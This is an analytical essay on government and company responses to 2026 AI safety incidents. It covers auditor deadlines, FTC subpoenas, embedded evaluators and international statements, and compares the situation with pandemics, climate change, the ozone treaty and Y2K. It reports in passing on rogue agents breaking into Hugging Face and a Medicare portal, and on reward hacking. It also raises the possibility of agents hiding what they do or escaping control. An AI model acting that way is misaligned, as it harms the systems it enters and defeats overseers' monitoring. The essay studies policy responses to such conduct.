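The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review its compliance.

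The controls are meant partly to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That nearly describes what happened to Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so this part of the accord clearly responds to those incidents.

These deadlines are better than most climate deadlines because they apply to specific acts by named companies, and anyone will be able to check in February whether each company has hired an auditor. But the acts are modest. Several of the companies already have safety teams and work with outside evaluators, so they could meet much of the December deadline by renaming existing arrangements. A company could also hire an auditor on time and never receive a report, because, as Stan points out, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline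 for finishing their work.

The accord leaves room for later laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. In Krznaric's terms, the officials had a crisis and used the ideas most readily available. Auditors and board committees are ordinary management tools that executives could accept in an afternoon. AI safety advocates had also proposed pauses and limits on capability, but had no movement strong enough to get these considered.

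### Investigators and evaluators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC wanted documents on recent safety incidents. The agency also asked about safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiry covers more than rogue agents. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connects the inquiry to scrutiny of incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

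The FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can therefore act more easily against a company that concealed a breach or exaggerated its safeguards than against one that openly says its agents are dangerous and keeps building them. By early December the FTC had announced no findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report, according to its statement *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our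 first phase of embedded assessments*.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably made these arrangements easier to agree on, although both companies had worked with outside evaluators before. They are also the part of the response that has gone furthest beyond promises. The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, though, because METR's staff need the companies' permission to stay, while bank examiners work for the government and don't need the bank's permission.

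### Statements on human control

Governments outside the United States have so far mostly issued statements. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and incident disclosure, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham's main argument was that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Incidents may have made the speech easier to give, but a forecast like the one in *AI 2027* would support it just as well. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

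Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the talks.

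Little of this can be traced to OpenAI's agents. The two countries have long had reasons to worry about each other's military AI, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The closest link is a channel for discussing AI incidents, which the United States announced after an earlier summit with China in September. It could be valuable if an agent broke into a Chinese system and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an attack.

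| Response | Link to the 2026 incidents | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Direct | Over by 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Uncertain, followed internal tests | Release cancelled |
| Australian rules | Direct | Planned |
| White House accord | Strong | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December |
| FTC inquiry | Strong, but covers privacy too | Subpoenas sent, no findings |
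| Evaluators inside labs | Probable | Access agreed at two companies |
| British "Manchester Compact" | Weak | Proposed for 2027 |
| US–Chinese statements | Weak, apart from the incident channel | No detailed agreement |

The responses most strongly linked to the incidents came mostly from the companies involved and the governments that oversee them. That is better than the pessimists of 2022 expected. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, a leading company had twice slowed its most valuable work and an American president who opposes heavy regulation had asked for audits. But none of the government measures yet prevents a company from training or releasing a model.

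### Has the neglect begun?

Some evidence already looks like the start of neglect. On the day Trump signed the accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. It resumed its most advanced training less than a month later. By late November it had a successor to the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in public use.

None of this proves that the company has lost interest in safety. A pause is supposed to end once the company has fixed the problem, and a later model may have met a standard that an earlier one failed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would be an expensive promise to keep. The government also set its deadlines in December, when the accord would have stalled if it had depended on a fading panic.

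It is too early to expect clear signs either way. France took about five years to run down its stock of FFP2 masks after the 2009 pandemic, and preparedness funding failed in the US Congress over more than a year. Neglect of AI safety may also be harder to see, because there is no large public budget to cut. The accord can lapse without a vote if companies do less each year and nobody objects. The measures that lasted after COVID-19 did so mostly because someone had to act to end them, and almost nothing in the AI response has that protection.

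The December and January deadlines will give the earliest evidence. Hiring auditors would show little by itself, but it would mean more if the companies named the auditors, published the standards they had agreed to and let the auditors report on whether the companies met them. If no auditor has published anything by the end of 2027, the accord will have served mainly as reassurance.

How a company responds to bad news would be more revealing. An evaluator will probably want, eventually, to publish something that embarrasses the company shortly before a major release. If the company accepts the report and renews the evaluator's access, the arrangement is working. A company that wanted to end the arrangement quietly could let the agreement expire or redact more of each report.

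Governments could also measure how long companies take to disclose incidents. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the next affected government hears within days, disclosure will have improved, regardless of the total number of incidents. Reliable figures would require a law specifying what companies must report and when, because a company that loses interest in safety will probably also be less willing to publish its failures.

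A long period without serious incidents would be the hardest to interpret. It might mean that the new controls work, that companies have stopped looking for incidents, or that agents have become better at hiding what they do. Officials who treated it as proof of safety would make the same mistake as a politician who closes a stockpile after ten years without a pandemic. Repeated minor incidents could also make people complacent. Those who have heard about 19 rogue agents and suffered no harm may pay less attention to the twentieth. Climate x AI proposes a movement that keeps up the pressure between incidents, though a broad movement might put jobs ahead of rogue AI.

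## How far the climate and pandemic comparisons apply to AI

Lessons about timing from climate change and pandemics apply to AI only if AI resembles those problems in the ways that affect timing. AI safety researchers were already debating the resemblance in the first months of COVID-19, and events have since tested some of their claims.

### Does COVID-19 resemble a slow takeoff?

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna started the argument with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020). The post uses fellow researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^¼ ≈ 1.19), compared with the usual rate of about 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

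Krakovna doubted that a slow AI takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. People often expect it to be safer because society could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three chances and that most institutions had wasted them, and expected the same with AI. Institutions had learned from SARS, but those lessons didn't fit a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. Some people were still calling it "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking panicky.

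Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. The pandemic brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas Shah expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour to change little as systems became more powerful. Most institutions responded to the pandemic within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI took years. He also thought people could prevent dangerous AI from being built at all, whereas they could only make pandemics rarer.

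Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought COVID-19 was closer to a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly in a world that had been paying little attention to it. In a slow takeoff, AI would gradually improve everywhere, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. The harm from COVID-19 was harder to see, since it took months of careful data analysis to show that the disease was worse than seasonal flu.

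Krakovna replied to Shah that a shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict, and that governments could do more to prevent pandemics, such as by tightening laboratory safety. Krakovna conceded to Barnett that AI would probably improve more gradually than epidemics worsen, which was a reason for optimism, but added that people might see AI's economic effects without expecting much more powerful systems. For example, someone with a household robot might say that worries about AI must be overblown because the robot had never tried to take over the world.

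### Which objections have held up

Shah was right that the causes would be familiar. In 2020 he gave the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. Six years later, OpenAI partly blamed the Hugging Face attack on the same kind of fault, agents that earned rewards in ways nobody intended. Knowing about this kind of fault didn't prevent the attack. Shah had already conceded that governments also failed to handle known problems during COVID-19, and OpenAI's executives reportedly kept to their release schedule after employees complained about poor monitoring.

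The point about having years to decide looks weaker now. The White House accord came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, so the government was nearly as quick as in early 2020. But the accord is voluntary, whereas in March 2020 governments closed schools and businesses. And if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, there may be little more than a year left. Shah also warned that AI might never put governments into crisis mode and that warning signs might not lead to action against the largest risks, and so far that caution looks justified.

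Shah's best objection to the pandemic comparison was that a company can choose not to release a model, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, but nobody has that choice with a virus. The cancellation doesn't show that every company will hold back a model. It also doesn't show that a company will hold back for long, since OpenAI had a successor in public use by late November.

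Barnett was right that people would notice AI, but this hasn't led them to share Krakovna's fear of rogue AI. Climate x AI cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job loss and only 27% about rogue AI, which came last. However, by the end of November 2026, the governments of Britain, the United States and China had all said that humans must keep control of AI, which is more agreement, at least in words, than Krakovna predicted.

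The acceleration of 2026, which surprised even Lifland and colleagues, most resembles a "medium" takeoff lasting months, rather than a sudden outbreak or a smooth climb. Krakovna had a medium takeoff in mind when she began writing the post. She thought the best guide to a takeoff of that speed was the pandemic response during 2020, and the best guide to a slower one was the world's readiness before 2020.

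A later LessWrong post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, draws on the whole course of the pandemic. It treats COVID-19 as a typical crisis and expects a typical response to AI as well, neither wise nor hopeless. It expects AI to become a partisan issue full of misinformation, and people to keep using advanced AI even after it has killed millions. It concludes that AI policy will do nothing to make AI safe unless governments become far more competent, and that researchers should settle for partial fixes.

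The prediction about politics is the most convincing, because American vaccine policy did become partisan. The rest of the argument assumes that planners should prepare for the median outcome. A critic replied that nobody knows what the median is. If there is a 49% chance that AI turns out fairly well or better and a 1% chance that nobody builds it, partial fixes look sensible. If there is a 97% chance of extinction or worse, the median outcome is itself a catastrophe, and preparing for it is no help. We can't learn from a single pandemic which of these is closer to the truth. The comparison with a virus that nobody could eradicate is also weak, because AI needs data centres and people to run them, though people may well want to do so.

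### Six features that affect timing

Comparing the dangers feature by feature is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" either of them.

| Feature | Climate change | Pandemics | Advanced AI | Effect on timing errors in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Weeks, once an outbreak starts | Months to decades, disputed | Late errors more likely |
| Who must change | Billions of emitters | Every government, most people | A few companies, one or two dozen states | Late errors less likely, for now |
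| Expert agreement | Strong | Strong on the threat, not its date | Weak | Both errors more likely |
| Benefits forgone | Large, but substitutes exist | Small in quiet years | Very large for a long pause, small for safety research | Late errors by companies, early errors if governments halt AI too soon |
| Damage | Mostly gradual | Sudden after quiet years | Gradual from job losses, perhaps sudden from takeover | Late errors more likely |
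| Second chance | Partial | Usually | None after a takeover | Late errors costlier, false alarms more common |

Writers who know climate policy disagree about what AI's speed implies. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" and urges immediate work on reducing the risks, because some experts fear a catastrophe within several years. Second Thoughts advised in 2023 that AI safety should play a long game, as climate advocates had. The United States passed its largest climate law 34 years after Hansen's testimony, which is far too long a wait on the timelines of Lifland and colleagues. But Second Thoughts' advice to build organisations and political relationships before settling on a policy also suits short timelines, because a group that already has allies in Congress can use a policy window that lasts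 only weeks.

Climate x AI points out that having fewer actors should make agreement easier. Trump needed only six companies for his accord, while nearly 200 governments couldn't agree on the Antalya pact. This advantage will probably shrink as more developers catch up, so an agreement among a few companies is worth more if it comes early.

When experts agree only weakly, governments may be tempted to wait for a consensus that may never come. Climate scientists could measure warming and eventually settle most of their dispute, but Second Thoughts notes that nobody can measure AI risk in the same way. Resources borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that even an unlikely climate catastrophe justifies strong policy. That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it could justify almost any precaution against almost any disaster. Governments also have to weigh a measure's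 cost against the risk it removes, and experts who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too. A government that listens to only one group of experts could therefore act too early as easily as too late.

AI's benefits make restraint harder to argue for. Climate x AI observes that nobody ever said fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates the benefits of coal and oil, which heated homes and powered most of the modern economy. The more important difference is that clean energy is now often cheaper than fossil fuels, whereas Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI. That may be too pessimistic, because customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Second Thoughts also says that safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to replace the world's energy system. That is true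 of research and testing, but a long pause would also delay medical advances and other benefits, so pausing too soon would do much more harm than starting research and testing too soon.

Most harms from AI will probably grow with its abilities, much as climate damage grows with each tenth of a degree of warming. Second Thoughts makes one exception, for the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is. Years without a takeover would therefore be weak evidence of how close that point was.

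Pandemics give governments practice. A later comment on Krakovna's post says countries generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although some banned travel after Omicron was already spreading at home. Small AI incidents could provide similar practice, but mostly for dangers that resemble them. People who believe there will be no second chance have good reason to raise the alarm on weak evidence, so they will raise more false alarms even if they judge the odds correctly.

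### Choosing failures in hindsight

Climate policy and the COVID-19 response are popular comparisons partly because they went badly. If governments dealt well with 90 out of 100 dangers, there would still be ten failures to write about, and people would remember those best. Two failures chosen in hindsight are therefore very weak evidence of how often governments fail.

The choice of cases also affects the earlier calculation about COVID-19, in which neglect lowered someone's confidence in the hopeful view from 50% to 36%. That drop is correct only if the person would have looked at COVID-19 however it had turned out. Someone who goes looking for a failure will find one whether the hopeful or the pessimistic view is right. Finding it is therefore no evidence for either view, and their confidence should stay at 50%. Krakovna's choice was less biased, because the pandemic was the obvious large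 crisis to write about in 2020.

Failures can still show how things go wrong, such as when a fixed budget goes to smallpox vaccine instead of masks. Learning how prevention works also requires cases in which people acted early. The treaty to protect the ozone layer and the effort to fix the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) are two of the best known. These cases are chosen just as selectively as the failures, so they can't show how often early action succeeds either.

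### The ozone treaty

In the early 1970s, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the convention disappointed many people because it covered research and monitoring but didn't limit any chemicals.

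Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the convention for the quick response to this warning, because it had already given the UN Environment Programme power to start negotiating limits. Pandemic advocates had far less in place in early 2021.

Industry resisted at first. Environmental History's *This Day in History* quotes a spokesman for DuPont, a major CFC producer, saying in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis". Even so, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*. The Antarctic expedition that identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the damage didn't finish until October, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making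 CFCs. Within weeks, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would phase them out.

Governments could act before the science was complete because they started with a modest rule. The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade, but negotiators designed it so that countries could tighten it as evidence grew. David Fahey, a co-chair of the treaty's scientific panel, said in Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that in 1987 countries had agreed "to build a brake pedal". Ninety-three countries agreed in 1990 to ban production of most of the chemicals. A fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes brought in governments that had hesitated over the cost, including India and China.

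This approach reduces the risk of both errors, because a modest first rule does little harm if the danger turns out to be small and gives governments something to build on if it turns out to be large. The ozone treaty is also a partial exception to the pattern that governments manage only dangers with no profitable industry behind them. But DuPont sold many other products and could sell substitutes for CFCs, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI. Ozone also never became a test of party loyalty, whereas climate change did and AI still might.

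### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s checking and repairing them, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The work cost an estimated $100 billion in the United States and perhaps $500 billion worldwide.

*Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000), the report of the committee that had overseen the effort, judged the spending necessary given what research showed in 1998 and early 1999. American output was then almost $10 trillion a year, so the $100 billion was worth spending if it removed a 10% chance of losing a tenth of one year's output, which was a defensible bet in 1998.

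The economist John Quiggin, who had been a sceptic at the time, argued that most of the money was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) points to countries that had done far less. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italy had no serious trouble. Many small businesses fixed things only after they broke. Even before 2000, there was evidence that the threat was overstated. Consultants had expected about 35% of failures to happen during 1999, but no critical system reportedly failed that year. If they had been right to expect even ten critical failures in total, and these occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would have been about 3%.

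The Senate committee's figures partly support Quiggin. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the end of the year, tests suggested that only 0.001% would. But the committee also partly explains why other countries reported so few failures. Countries that started late could copy other people's methods, and many kept extra staff ready or switched to manual operation. Some set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Many failures also went unreported, since companies had no reason to publicise them.

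It was therefore reasonable to start the Y2K work and to finish it for hospitals, banks and power companies, but not to keep checking fax machines and microwave ovens late in 1999. Officials in the 1976 swine flu programme made a similar mistake when they failed to scale back their plans as the danger receded.

Y2K also shows that governments and companies sometimes do prepare. Quiggin explains that managers who skipped repairs risked lawsuits and blame if anything failed, while nobody would punish them for spending too much. Knowing the date also helped. According to the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury noted that Y2K, unlike most economic shocks, had a precisely known date. AI has no such date, but legal liability could give companies a similar reason to prepare, and possibly to overprepare.

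### When prevention works, nothing happens

When New Year's Day 2000 passed quietly, the people who had repaired computers for Y2K took credit and the sceptics felt vindicated, because a prevented disaster and a false alarm look the same from outside. Newsday reported that John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, testified that he knew of no one working on Y2K who thought they hadn't averted a major risk. These people knew the systems best, but they also had the most reason to believe their work had mattered. Most other people remember a panic. The historian Zachary Loeb, in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), says that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember it "as being a joke". Quiggin's retrospective, *Y2K*, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years.

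When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it takes other evidence to tell whether it was prevented or the warning was a false alarm. For Y2K, the best evidence is the experience of countries and businesses that did little to prepare, which suggests that the danger was smaller than the warnings implied. No such comparison exists for the ozone layer, but scientists can measure each step from the treaty to the recovery. The UN's World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of recovery with climate models and attributed it to the fall in these chemicals with high statistical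 confidence.

Such evidence takes decades to collect, and single years can mislead. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole may not close until about 2066, and governments may stop monitoring it long before then, even though the treaty has been successful. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO fears the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

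This evidence will be harder to get for AI safety. Chlorine in the atmosphere is easy to measure, but there is no equivalent measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster. Companies that take fewer precautions could serve as a comparison, as Italy did for Y2K, but if one of them lost control of a powerful system, everybody would suffer. Records made before a decision may be the best substitute. Nobody will see what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, but if OpenAI published the test results that led it to cancel the release, outsiders could judge whether there had been anything to prevent.
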